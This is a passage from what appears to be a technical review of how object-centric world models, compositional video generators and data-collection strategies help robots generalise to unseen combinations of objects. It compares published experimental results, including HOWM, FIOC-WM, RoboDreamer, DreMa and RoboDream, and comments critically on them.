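1. A network called Slot Attention divides the image into slots that compete to account for its pixels. It learns by trying to redraw the image from the slots.
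2. A module called Action Attention computes a matrix of weights, one for each pairing of a slot with a library object. Multiplying the list of actions by this matrix gives each slot its own action. The model gets no labels for this and has to learn it from which object moved after which action.
3. A graph neural network with K slots predicts the next state.
4. During training, HOWM uses the same weights to put the predicted slots and the actual next slots into library order, then compares them.

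To predict several steps ahead, HOWM assigns every later action using the slot order of the first frame, so it doesn't have to match the slots again at each step. The weights can be fractional, so an object can be partly assigned to the wrong slot. The guarantee for perfect binding therefore doesn't apply to HOWM in practice, and Zhao and colleagues call its generalisation "soft".

### Gaps on unseen sets of objects

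The experiments used a five-by-five board with five objects at a time. Each action moves one object by one square unless the edge or another object blocks it. The models were trained on random moves in 100 different sets of objects. A library of N = 10 objects has 252 possible sets of five, and a library of N = 30 has 142,506. With N = 5 there is only one possible set, so those results are a control with no new combination.

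The score is the mean reciprocal rank. After the model predicts five steps ahead, the test ranks the true state among other states by how close each is to the prediction, then averages one divided by that rank. A score of 100% means the true state always ranked first. The table gives the scores on held-out sets, with the generalisation gap in brackets.

| World model | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
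|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per library object | 99.9% (0.0) | 99.9% (0.0) | 99.9% (0.1) | Out of memory |
| One slot per visible object, no learned binding | 99.9% (0.1) | 43.7% (55.3) | 32.2% (67.8) | 29.4% (70.6) |
| HOWM | 92.3% (4.7) | 84.2% (12.7) | 75.1% (22.9) | 81.8% (16.3) |
| No separate objects | 61.8% (26.2) | 55.0% (41.6) | 11.2% (30.3) | 7.6% (26.2) |

The model without learned binding had separate slots and shared rules. It predicted its training sets almost perfectly, but its score fell to between 29% and 44% on new sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having memorised which action moved which slot in each training set. Separate representations and shared rules are therefore not enough for combinatorial generalisation, even on a toy board.

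A slot for every library object closes the gap almost completely, but the model needed 8.1 GB of memory for a library of 20, against 3.7 GB for HOWM, and exceeded the 10 GB limit at 30. HOWM keeps most of the benefit at a lower cost. It did worse in a version of the board where the objects are cars with their own headings. With libraries of 10 and 20 cars, it scored 63.2% and 65.3% on new sets, with gaps of about 31 points. (These are the figures in the main text. The paper's appendix has HOWM's results for the two boards the other way round, and there its score with 30 ordinary shapes is only 47.7%.)

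Nearly all pairs of objects in the held-out sets had also probably appeared together in training, so the model would already have passed messages between them. If the 100 training sets were close to a random sample, they included about 90% of all pairs from the library of 30 and practically all pairs from the smaller libraries. Training scenes contained five objects, as many as the test scenes, so the experiment doesn't test generalisation from one object to several. Zhao and colleagues measured only prediction and left planning to later work.

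### Stacking blocks with a robot arm

Biza and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated robot arm that picks up and stacks blocks. Their Factored World Model receives the objects already separated. A bounding box marks each block in two camera views, and the model receives a small crop from each view with its coordinates. The actions, "pick at (x, y)" and "place at (x, y)", specify a location rather than an object. The edge and node networks both receive the action's coordinates and must infer which blocks it affects.

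Biza and colleagues tested the model on two sets of structures. In the first, which used six cubes, the model trained on recordings of a robot building a stack of four and was tested on four wall and staircase structures. The second used eight blocks of four shapes. The model trained on eight of 16 structures, each three levels high with a roof, and was tested on the other eight. An expert with added randomness produced 200,000 transitions for each set. The expert occasionally built one of the held-out shape structures by accident, and the researchers deleted those episodes.

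The held-out structures arrange familiar parts in new ways, but they reuse relations between blocks from the training structures. For example, a model that has learned what happens when a triangle goes on top of a cube can apply this to four held-out structures that include the same step. The training recordings also already involve several blocks and show blocks resting on each other.

The model's predictions were nearly as accurate on the new structures as on the training task. For the cubes, which are 3 cm wide, the average error in block position was 1.27 cm on the training task and 1.05 cm on the new structures. For the mixed shapes, it was 0.51 cm and 0.68 cm. In a second test, the model had to pick out the one sequence of actions that builds a structure from a set that also included ten slightly altered sequences that don't. It did so 99.4% of the time on both old and new cube structures,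 and about 93% with the mixed shapes.

A version with a single undivided state never identified the right sequence, even on the training tasks. The comparison therefore shows that representing objects separately helps the model learn stacking at all, but not whether it also helps the model generalise to new combinations.

The planner looks only one action ahead. It receives an example of the finished structure, tries 10,000 possible pick or place locations in the model, and scores each result by roughly how many steps each block is from its goal. A block in the gripper counts as one step away, and a misplaced block on the table counts as two. For the mixed shapes, the planner also receives the order in which to place the blocks, so it only has to find the movements. The tasks take up to 12 pick and place actions, while the training data has at most eight.

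| Planning success | Cubes, training | Cubes, held out | Shapes, training | Shapes, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models averaged | 95.0% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| 1 model | 35.0% | 23.8% | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| 20 models, simple distance to goal | 30.0% | 1.2% | 27.5% | 25.0% |

The model ranked action sequences as well on new cube structures as on old ones, yet planning success fell by 20 points on the new ones, with large differences between structures. The planner also depended on help from outside the world model. With one model instead of 20, it often chose an action whose outcome that model had wrongly predicted to be good. When the planner scored results by simple distance to the goal, it almost never built a new cube structure and tended to push blocks around instead of lifting them.

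Biza and colleagues then ran the planner on a physical arm without further training. They made six attempts at each of five cube structures. The arm completed 12 of the 30 and placed about 85% of the blocks correctly on average. The planner usually chose the right block and the right place to put it, but small errors in picking and placing added up, so most failures came near the end. To avoid the differences between simulated and real images, they used a version of the model that takes only bounding boxes as input. The simulated cube environment also has five structures, one of which is the training task, so the 40% success rate is probably not entirely zero-shot.

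### From two pushed objects to three

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the number of objects grows. Their model, FIOC-WM, finds objects by applying slot attention to features from a pretrained vision network. It divides each slot into constant properties, such as colour and mass, and changing ones, such as position and speed. The changing part dᵢ of object i follows this rule, with random noise left out:

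dᵢ(t+1) = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σ_{j∈N(i)} f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

Here c stands for an object's constant properties, a is the action, and N(i) is the set of objects that interact with object i at that moment. Objects outside N(i) have no effect on the prediction for object i. Equivariance alone does not guarantee this independence, which holds as long as the model identifies N(i) correctly. The model learns from data which objects are interacting, and the set it identifies can change at every step.

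The policy's upper level chooses the next interaction to bring about, such as gripper with cube, and its lower level finds the movements that produce it. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes cubes and operates switches, agents trained on pushing two cubes and then had to push three. In a combined test, agents trained on two pushes and on two switches, then had to do two pushes and three switches in one task. Both tests were zero-shot, but in the combined one the agents received a separate reward for each part, which gave them the task's division into parts.

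Another experiment trained agents with three objects and tested them with six and eight. The table compares FIOC-WM with EIT, which represents objects separately but has no world model, and with TD-MPC2 and Dreamer-V3, whose world models use one state for the whole scene.

| Success rate | FIOC-WM | EIT | TD-MPC2 | Dreamer-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 2 (training) | 95% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Push 3 | 86% | 83% | 79% | 81% |
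| 2 pushes and 3 switches | 81% | 73% | 65% | 66% |
| 3 objects (training) | 93% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| 6 objects | 81% | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| 8 objects | 70% | 62% | 53% | 44% |

The step from two cubes to three is weak evidence for separate representations. Dreamer-V3 managed it 81% of the time without them, and FIOC-WM's lead of five points is smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage is much clearer when the number of objects doubles or the task mixes two skills. (For the tests with six and eight objects, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane say that they kept the world model fixed, which leaves open whether the policies trained further.)

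EIT came within eight points of FIOC-WM in every row, although it doesn't predict how objects will move. Much of the benefit on larger sets of objects therefore seems to come from dividing the scene into objects. FIOC-WM's remaining lead can't be attributed to prediction alone, because its two-level policy also differs from EIT's policy. On Libero, a benchmark of household tasks, removing the upper level of the policy cut success on new sets of objects from 70% to 42%, a bigger drop than any change to the world model caused.

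### Kitchen tests that allow more training

FIOC-WM's agent trained on two sequences of four kitchen subtasks, then reached 73% on a third (microwave, kettle, sliding cabinet, hinged cabinet) after 200,000 further training steps, so this result is not zero-shot. Dreamer-V3 reached 59% under the same conditions.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents MIST-WM, a different approach to reusing what a model has learned. MIST-WM starts from Dreamer-V3's single latent state and learns a mask that keeps only the parts needed to predict the reward for the current task. The policy receives only those parts. In a block-stacking simulation, the selected parts tracked the cubes' positions almost perfectly but contained little information about whether the gripper was open. The mask separates what matters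 for a task from what doesn't, but unlike a set of slots, it doesn't necessarily separate one object from another.

The kitchen experiment comes close to the strict form of the problem. MIST-WM first learns separate tasks with the microwave, kettle, stove, light and cabinet. It then has to complete two four-task sequences, one with the microwave, kettle, stove and light, and the other with the microwave, stove, light and sliding cabinet. But it gets 125,000 steps of practice on these sequences, compared with the 50,000 listed for learning a single kitchen task. MIST-WM did better than the other world models given the same practice, which shows that its representation helps an agent learn new combinations faster. Like MOTO's final score, though, this isn't a zero-shot result.

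### Finding the objects in an image

All of these models depend on a component that divides the image into objects. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) call this a major barrier to using their object-factored system in the real world, because current methods struggle to separate objects in complex, realistic scenes. Even on the Object Library's simple board, with libraries of 10 and 20 objects, Slot Attention was likely to miss objects in a third to a half of training runs, and Zhao and colleagues built HOWM on the best runs. If the model loses an object at one step, its predictions for all later steps are likely to be wrong.

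A better object detector might reduce this problem without any change to the world model. Biza and colleagues assumed that such a detector already exists. In simulation the boxes came from the simulator, and on the real robot each block had its own colour so that simple colour matching could find it. Their results show what the rules can do once the objects are known, but a cluttered kitchen would be much harder to separate into objects. Even perfect separation would not guarantee success on new combinations, since world models in the AnyGoal experiments, described later, failed on new pairings even with exact object states.

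Representing objects separately doesn't always improve performance on familiar tasks. In reaching for a target object and lifting a block, Vakhitov and colleagues' system performed about as well as a model that didn't separate objects. Neither task held out any combinations of objects, so this result provides little evidence about new ones.

### More objects and more contact

The number of possible interactions grows with the number of objects. Seven objects form 21 pairs and twenty form 190, and a network that computes a message for every pair slows down accordingly. This is still far slower than the exponential growth in configurations. Most pairs also leave each other alone at any given moment. When Feng, Lippe and Magliacane made FIOC-WM treat every pair as interacting, its success on new sets of objects in Libero fell from 70% to 52%. (Agents in that test had a million further steps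 of training.)

However, identifying which pairs interact gets harder as objects are added. In a simulation of moving shapes, FIOC-WM's error in recovering the true interactions rose from 0.12 on new sets of four objects to 0.32 on new sets of ten, where 0 is perfect. Some effects also pass through more than two objects, as when a misplaced block knocks over a tower. Biza and colleagues handled these by stacking several graph network layers, so that messages can travel from block to block. With only one layer, the model identified the right action sequence for new shape structures 73.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the full version.

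Contact is a more serious difficulty. The Object Library experiments largely avoided it by filtering the data so that an object moved freely in 90% of transitions. The block-stacking results address it better, because every structure depends on contact and the model still predicted new structures accurately. It could do this because its training data contained many examples of blocks touching, and the edge network could apply what it learned from one pair to another pair of the same kind.

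Single-object demonstrations give the edge network no examples of contact between a kettle and a microwave door. The network would have to learn a shared contact rule from other objects, and that rule would help only if those objects collide in much the same way as the kettle and door.

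## Building unseen scenes from separate parts: RoboDreamer, DreMa and RoboDream

Object-factored world models still depend on a trained network to apply its rules correctly to an unfamiliar combination. A more direct approach keeps the parts of a scene separate and assembles them each time the system generates a scene. RoboDreamer assembles a video from the phrases of an instruction, as a plan for a robot to follow. DreMa assembles a simulated scene from 3D copies of real objects, and RoboDream assembles a video from a robot motion, a background and pictures of objects. Both produce extra demonstrations for training a policy.

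### One prediction per phrase

In *RoboDreamer*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a world model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and generates a short video of the robot following the instruction. An inverse model infers the action between each frame and the next. The robot executes these actions, and the world model generates a new video from time to time to correct for errors.

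The video generator works by diffusion, like the kitchen policy that Sohal and colleagues trained, but it produces images instead of actions. At each denoising step, an ordinary text-to-video model predicts the noise once, using the whole instruction. RoboDreamer first splits the instruction into a verb phrase, which gives the action, and prepositional phrases, which give the spatial relations. For example, "place water bottle into bottom drawer" becomes "place water bottle" and "into bottom drawer". Each step then works as follows:

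1. The network predicts the noise in the current video, given only "place water bottle".
2. The same network predicts the noise again, given only "into bottom drawer".
3. RoboDreamer combines the two predictions and uses the result to remove some of the noise.

This procedure comes from treating the probability of a video τ, given an instruction L with N phrases l₁ to l_N, as a product:

p(τ | L) ∝ ∏ᵢ p(τ | lᵢ)^(1/N)

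A video is likely under this formula only if every phrase makes it likely. In a diffusion model, multiplying the probabilities in this way corresponds to averaging the noise predictions εᵢ for the separate phrases. When generating a video, RoboDreamer uses a slightly more general rule:

ε̃ = ε₀ + w Σᵢ (εᵢ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the prediction with no text, and w sets how strongly the phrases steer the video. The rule gives the plain average when w = 1/N.

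During training, RoboDreamer picks a random subset of an instruction's phrases, averages their predictions and compares the average with the noise actually added to the recorded video. Sometimes the subset is a single phrase. Without these single-phrase cases, the predictions for two phrases might be correct only when averaged with each other, and would be useless in a new pairing.

### Unseen instructions

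Zhou and colleagues trained RoboDreamer on about 70,000 real robot demonstrations of some 500 tasks from the RT-1 dataset. They held out randomly chosen instructions for testing. At least three people rated each generated video as 1 if the robot's plan looked executable and completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

| Videos rated successful | Seen instructions | Unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| AVDC (earlier video model) | 63.1% | 46.9% |
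| HiP (earlier video model) | 70.3% | 50.1% |
| RoboDreamer without phrase splitting | 85.5% | 68.8% |
| RoboDreamer | 90.1% | 81.3% |

Splitting the instruction reduced the drop on unseen instructions from 16.7 points to 8.8. This is the best evidence that combining predictions helps with new combinations, because the versions with and without splitting otherwise use the same model. Splitting accounts for only 12.5 points of the 34.4-point lead over AVDC. The sample was also small, with about 128 videos from more than 20 instructions, so 12.5 points is at most 16 videos.

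The version without splitting still succeeded on more than two thirds of unseen instructions, so an undivided video model can combine familiar words to some extent. *Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) gives the example of an undivided model that was trained on "pick apple" and "open jar" and generated a correct video for "pick jar".

RoboDreamer can also combine phrases with a picture of the goal, which raised its score on unseen instructions to 95.8%. But the goal pictures were the final frames of the real recordings, so the model no longer had to work out the new arrangement.

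No robot carried out the actions in the videos generated for unseen instructions. Zhou and colleagues tested execution separately on six tasks in RLBench, a robot simulation, and describe no held-out combinations there. RoboDreamer succeeded in 49.3% of attempts on average, compared with 41.0% for UniPi, which uses an undivided video model. The experiments therefore test video prediction on new combinations, but not task success on them. RoboDreamer also generalised poorly to many real-world images outside its dataset.

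### When the parts conflict

Zhou and colleagues argue that their product formula "will generalize perfectly" if each phrase resembles those in training. This is plausible for the water bottle example, because both phrases describe the same event, but much less so for two events that the training data always show separately.

Suppose every demonstration involves one object, and a system splits an instruction into "open the microwave" and "move the kettle". The kettle stands still in every microwave video, so the prediction for "open the microwave" favours videos in which the kettle doesn't move. Suppose also that each phrase gives a probability of 98% to its own object moving alone, 1% to both moving, 0.5% to only the other object moving and 0.5% to neither moving. The product formula gives √(0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01 for both moving and √(0.98 × 0.005) = 0.07 for each object moving alone. After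 rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the requested video, in which both objects move, has a probability of only about 6%. A larger w can raise this share, but the result then depends on the network's predictions for videos in which both objects move, and the training data contain no such videos.

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a correct combination in a way that suits this case better. The combined result has to match each model only in the aspect that model covers, so the microwave model would determine the door and the kettle model would determine the kettle. Such a combination doesn't always exist. In the kitchen, both models would also cover the arm, which can't be in two places at once. Even when a combination exists, a diffusion model may fail to generate it. In one of the paper's image experiments, yellow objects combined correctly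 with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones.

Averaging also ignores the order of events, as Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ManipDreamer*. They found RoboDreamer videos in which a bag of crisps stayed on the counter after the robot had put it in a drawer, and others in which an object suddenly appeared in the gripper. In another, a chocolate bar was in the gripper and on the counter at the same time.

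ManipDreamer replaces the separate predictions with a single one, guided by the instruction's verbs and prepositions in order. It also receives extra information about the first frame, such as depth and the outlines of objects. On unseen task combinations, this visual information raised the videos' pixel-level similarity to real recordings from 19.55 to 21.05 decibels. Adding the ordered words as well gave 20.98. By this measure, the improvement came from the better description of the starting scene, not the handling of the instruction. However, pixel similarity is a poor test of whether the robot followed the instruction, because most of the image is background.

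Multiplying predictions can also make the output less varied, which is a drawback for systems meant to generate diverse training data. *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* (2026) notes that a product favours outcomes to which every component assigns high probability, and that it can become over-confident as components are added.

### DreMa moves real objects in a simulator

In *Dream to Manipulate*, Barcellona, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of combining predictions by building an explicit 3D scene. Their system, DreMa, works in five steps:

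1. A camera records the table from many angles, and a segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each object.
2. A method called Gaussian splatting represents each object as a cloud of small coloured blobs, adjusted until images rendered from the blobs match the camera's images.
3. DreMa turns each cloud into a solid shape and places it in PyBullet, a physics simulator, along with a model of the robot.
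4. It moves the objects and applies the same movement to the demonstrated gripper path. If the objects turn by 30 degrees around a point on the table, so does the path.
5. The simulated robot follows the new path. DreMa keeps the demonstration only if the objects end up within 1.5 cm of where they should be.

DreMa uses the PyBullet simulator to calculate motion from Newtonian mechanics, with fixed values that Barcellona and colleagues chose for properties such as mass and friction. DreMa learns only the objects' appearance and shape. It is therefore a world model in a looser sense than RoboDreamer, but it has an advantage for new combinations, since a simulator can calculate a collision between two objects that no demonstration brought together.

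DreMa stores each object separately and could in principle mix them, but the published experiments make little use of this advantage. The transformations move all the objects on the table together, which changes their position relative to the robot or the table but keeps their arrangement relative to one another. The experiments therefore mainly test new positions of a familiar layout rather than new combinations of objects.

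Barcellona and colleagues started with 37 demonstrations across nine RLBench tasks and generated 831 more. They trained an existing policy, PerAct, separately on each task. Its average success rate was 16.0% with the original demonstrations, 19.1% with the generated ones alone, and 25.1% with both. The best of three simpler methods, which added unrelated objects to the images, reached 20.1%.

The gain was larger on a real robot arm. Barcellona and colleagues report that average success across five tasks rose from 31.7% to 62.9%. With objects in positions unlike those in the demonstrations, it rose from 25.0% to 58.3%, although the individual task scores average slightly less, at 20% and 54%. They describe this as learning from one demonstration per task variation, but each task had three to five demonstrations in all. In the task of placing one block on another, the four recorded demonstrations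 alone gave 55% success, the generated demonstrations alone gave 50%, and the two together gave 90%.

The 1.5 cm check removes demonstrations in which the robot can't reach an object or an object falls off the table. It can't detect wrong physics, because the same simulator produces the result and checks it. When Barcellona and colleagues compared DreMa's predictions with real demonstrations, the predicted final positions of the objects were off by 1.0 cm for picking up a block, but by about 5 cm for picking up shapes and for pushing.

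### RoboDream paints objects around a motion

RoboDream, a different system from RoboDreamer, generates training videos without building a 3D scene. In *RoboDream*, Ye, Xue and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose video model using about 40,000 recordings from DROID, a collection of real robot demonstrations in many environments. The model receives three separate visual inputs:

- a rendered video of the robot moving alone, with nothing around it
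- a picture of the background without the task's objects
- a picture of those objects on a blank canvas, at random positions, angles and sizes

It also receives the written instruction and the robot's numerical trajectory. Because the robot's motion is an input, each generated video comes with known actions that a real arm can perform.

Ye and colleagues reused one recorded motion with a different marker, in a new room, from a new camera angle, and for a different task. For example, a motion that put a marker into a bowl became one that put a cube into a cup. They note that changing the task in this way works only if the robot can grasp both objects in the same way. Some of these changes go beyond combinatorial generalisation because the backgrounds and objects were absent from the training data.

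To test the videos as training data, Ye and colleagues retrieved DROID recordings with similar instructions and regenerated them with the objects and background from their laboratory. They then trained policies for three pick-and-place tasks and one wiping task on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task. A correct grasp followed by a failed placement earned half a point.

| Training data | Average score |
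|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 36.3% |
| 100 retrieved recordings, unchanged | 0% |
| 100 generated videos | 15.0% |
| Real demonstrations and unchanged recordings | 45.0% |
| Real demonstrations and generated videos | 62.5% |

Adding unchanged recordings to the real demonstrations raised the score by almost 9 points, so the generated images account for the remaining 17.5 points. With more generated videos, the average levelled off at just over 70%. The policy had real demonstrations from the test setup in the mixed conditions, so the closest figure to a zero-shot result is the 15.0% from generated videos alone.

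In another experiment, an operator moved the robot through a task with no objects present, and RoboDream added the objects afterwards. Collecting 50 motions this way took 55 minutes, compared with about two hours for 50 real demonstrations. The same motions were used for all three pick-and-place tasks. The resulting policies scored 32.5%, close to the 36.3% for policies trained on real demonstrations.

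A planner needs a model that takes the objects' positions as fixed and predicts what a motion will do to them. RoboDream can instead put objects wherever the motion would succeed, because none of its visual inputs specifies where they stand. The written instruction may also lead RoboDream to show a successful result regardless of the motion. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) also separates the robot's motion from the static scene, but it leaves the intended action and outcome out of the text, so the model can't copy the result from the instruction.

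### Training data for tasks with no demonstrations

Neither DreMa nor RoboDream tested policies on a systematic set of held-out combinations. Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) did in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, but they used exact positions instead of images. In their simulation, each task combines one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings and one of four goals, such as pushing the object or putting it on a shelf, which makes 64 tasks for a single robot arm. They trained a diffusion model on data from 14 of these tasks and used it to generate data for the other 50.

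The model generates individual steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It has a separate encoder and decoder for every element, such as the box or the wall, and a shared network learns how the elements affect each other. Pham and colleagues then trained a policy for each task on the generated data alone and tested it in the simulator. If the policy did well enough, they added that task's generated data to the diffusion model's training set and repeated the process.

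The average success rate on 32 held-out tasks was about 33% in the first round and 55% after four rounds of improvement. The first-round result is close to zero-shot, but reaching 55% depended on testing policies on the held-out tasks to decide which data to keep. The separate encoders mattered, since a similar network that divided the state into arbitrary pieces did worst of all in the first round. Generating data did better than training one policy with the same kind of structure directly on the 14 tasks only after the simulator had begun to filter the data.

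These systems all rely on people to name the parts. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) instead presents a method that learns the parts from videos of tabletop tasks and recombines them across demonstrations. When a simulated robot carried out the recombined videos, it reached states that did not appear in the demonstrations. This is useful for exploration, but reaching a new state is easier than completing a chosen new task.

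### Contact between objects

A video can look right to a human rater without being physically possible, and the success criteria in these experiments often don't test the physics. In DreMa's real-robot pushing task, an attempt counted as successful if the screwdriver in the gripper touched the cube, regardless of where the cube then went. In the block task, an attempt could succeed even if the upper block didn't stay on the lower one.

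None of the experiments with RoboDreamer, DreMa or RoboDream isolates collisions between two objects that the robot has moved, such as the kettle and the pan in the kitchen. DreMa is the best equipped to handle them because its simulator calculates all contacts at once, but the result depends on accurate shapes and friction. Objects that touch in the original scene need extra processing to separate their shapes. DreMa also can't yet reconstruct objects with moving parts, which rules out the microwave door.

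Stacking blocks depends more on contact between objects than most of the simulated tasks do, and both systems tested on it had low success rates. RoboDreamer stacked the blocks in 18.5% of attempts. DreMa's generated demonstrations raised PerAct's success rate from 2.8% to 11.6%.

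## How many combinations the training data must contain

Object slots, phrase-by-phrase video generation and simulated scenes all build the separation between objects into the system. This may be unnecessary if an undivided network can learn to recombine objects from training data with enough different combinations. The undivided model in the Object Library experiments did badly on new sets of objects even after training on 100 of the 252 possible sets, but later, larger experiments had better results.

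### Seventy combinations of falling objects

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which objects fall and collide. The model receives the first frame, where everything is at rest, and generates the rest of a 32-frame video. The scenes contain no robot and the model receives no actions, so the experiment can't test whether a model stays sensitive to actions in new combinations of objects. The AnyGoal experiments, described later, test this.

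Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and fixed balls. There are 70 ways to choose four types from eight, and Kang and colleagues call each one a template. They set aside 10 templates for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Each training template had 100,000 videos, in which the objects' sizes and positions varied.

The six templates already include every pair of types, and no smaller set could. Each of the eight types has seven possible partners and appears with only three of them per template, so it must appear in at least three templates. That makes at least 24 appearances, which require six templates at four types each.

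Ten people watched 100 generated videos of the test templates and judged, on first impression, whether each one obeyed the laws of physics. The table also gives the pixel-level similarity between the generated and true videos, in decibels (higher is better).

| Parameters | Training templates | Abnormal videos, familiar templates | Abnormal videos, new templates | Similarity, familiar | Similarity, new |
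|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% | 32.4 | 27.3 |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% | 30.9 | 27.0 |

Most of the improvement came between 6 and 30 templates. Model size also mattered, since the smaller model did worse with 60 templates than the larger one did with 30. Even the best model made some gross errors, in which a ball vanished, a rigid bar broke in two or a ball passed through a bar.

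Kang and colleagues conclude that variety of combinations matters more than volume of data. Their runs can't separate the two, because each added template came with another 100,000 videos. But one result gives their conclusion some indirect support. With six templates, only 3% of the model's videos of familiar scenes looked abnormal, so it had enough data to learn those scenes well.

The fall in abnormal videos from 67% to 10% also overstates how accurate the predictions became, because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome. Between 6 and 60 templates, the gap in abnormal videos between new and familiar templates shrank from 64 points to 8, but the gap in pixel similarity only shrank from 7.3 decibels to 5.1. Kang and colleagues note that a one-pixel difference can decide whether a ball fits through a gap, which makes some outcomes hard to predict from the image, but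 this difficulty affects familiar templates too. A planner needs to know where the objects will end up, and judged by pixel similarity, the new combinations remained much harder to predict.

### Properties that always occur together

The share of combinations in the training data is by itself a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. In a simpler experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares moving at constant speed. These are two of the four possible combinations of colour and shape, a larger share than 30 templates out of 70. When the first frames showed one of the other two combinations, the model turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 test cases.

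Colour and shape were perfectly correlated in that training set, so nothing in it showed that they could vary separately. The model appears to have matched its input to the most similar training example, giving colour more weight than shape. In similar tests with other pairs of properties, the order from most to least weight was colour, size, speed, shape. The effect was weaker when size and speed varied over a range instead of taking two extreme values, and the model usually preserved both size and speed in that case.

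Robot policies take similar shortcuts. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, fine-tuned six pretrained policies on demonstrations in which, for example, each colour always appeared on the same type of object. They then gave the policies instructions that no object in the scene fully matched, such as "grasp the blue cup" when there was only a blue star and a red cup. All six policies followed the colour more often than the object type. One of them, the VLA π0.5, followed the colour in about 79% of the cases where it clearly followed one or the other.

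### Which combinations to collect

If K factors of a scene can each take N values, there are N^K possible combinations. Showing every value at least once takes only about N × K changes to the scene. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether imitation policies trained on such a small selection of combinations could handle the rest.

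Their real robot had to put a fork in a container. The five factors were the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the table's height and the table's texture. With four values each, they give 4⁵ = 1,024 settings. Gao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among them:

- **L** starts from a base setting and changes one factor at a time, with all the others at their base values. This takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 settings.
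- **Stair** also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. It too needs 16 settings, but these include more varied combinations.
- **Diagonal** changes every factor at once to a value not yet used. It covers all the values in four settings, although each new setting takes five changes.

They first compared these strategies in simulation, with ten values per factor. When two factors varied, policies trained with only 20 changes performed nearly as well as those trained on all 100 combinations. When five factors varied, only Stair clearly beat a random choice of settings. It was also the only strategy that improved much when they doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 without increasing the number of changes. Extra demonstrations helped little unless the combinations were varied enough, which supports the claim Kang and colleagues could not test directly.

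On the real robot, each strategy used 160 demonstrations. Gao and colleagues tested the L policies in settings where two factors differed from the base at once, which never happens in the L data. For some policies, they added BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations, to the training data. They also tested policies in two new kitchens, where some individual conditions, such as the lighting and table texture, were new.

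| Demonstrations | Earlier robot data | New pairs of values | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | Yes | Not tested | 31 of 40 |
| L | Yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| L | No | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Stair | No | Not tested | 0 of 40 |
| Base setting only | Yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

The policy needed both the varied demonstrations and the earlier data to do well. Its success also depended on which factors were combined. It succeeded in 8 of 9 trials with a new fork and a new table height, but in only 2 of 9 with a new fork position and a new table height. Fork position and table height both change the movement needed to grasp the fork, so the robot had to make a grasp that no demonstration showed. Gao and colleagues suggest that data collection may have to cover combinations of such physical factors more fully.

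Qi and colleagues built on this work by collecting more examples of the factors that policies tend to neglect, such as size and the verb in the instruction. When all five factors in their instructions varied, their strategy did better with 400 demonstrations than L or random selection did with 800. But when only the verb and size varied, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time with their strategy and 68% with random selection.

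### More combinations with the same number of demonstrations

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the variety of tasks from the number of demonstrations more cleanly. They had a simulated robot pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and divided it among different numbers of tasks. Each training set included every object, container and button at least once. The error in the table is the policy's training loss, which measures how far its predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones.

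| Training tasks | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

Error on familiar tasks hardly changed, while error on new tasks fell by more than three quarters. The amount of data was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the variety of combinations.

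New tasks were easier when the training data contained more of their pairs, such as the same object with the same container. Wang and colleagues therefore chose 16 tasks that together contain every pair exactly once. A policy trained on these succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success of a policy trained on all 64.

Six templates also covered every pair in Kang and colleagues' physics scenes, yet 67% of the videos of new templates looked wrong. The results probably differ because the robot's three subtasks happen one after another and barely affect each other. In the physics scenes, one collision changes the next, so a pair's behaviour depends on the other objects present. Wang and colleagues accept that longer tasks may require training on combinations of more than two parts.

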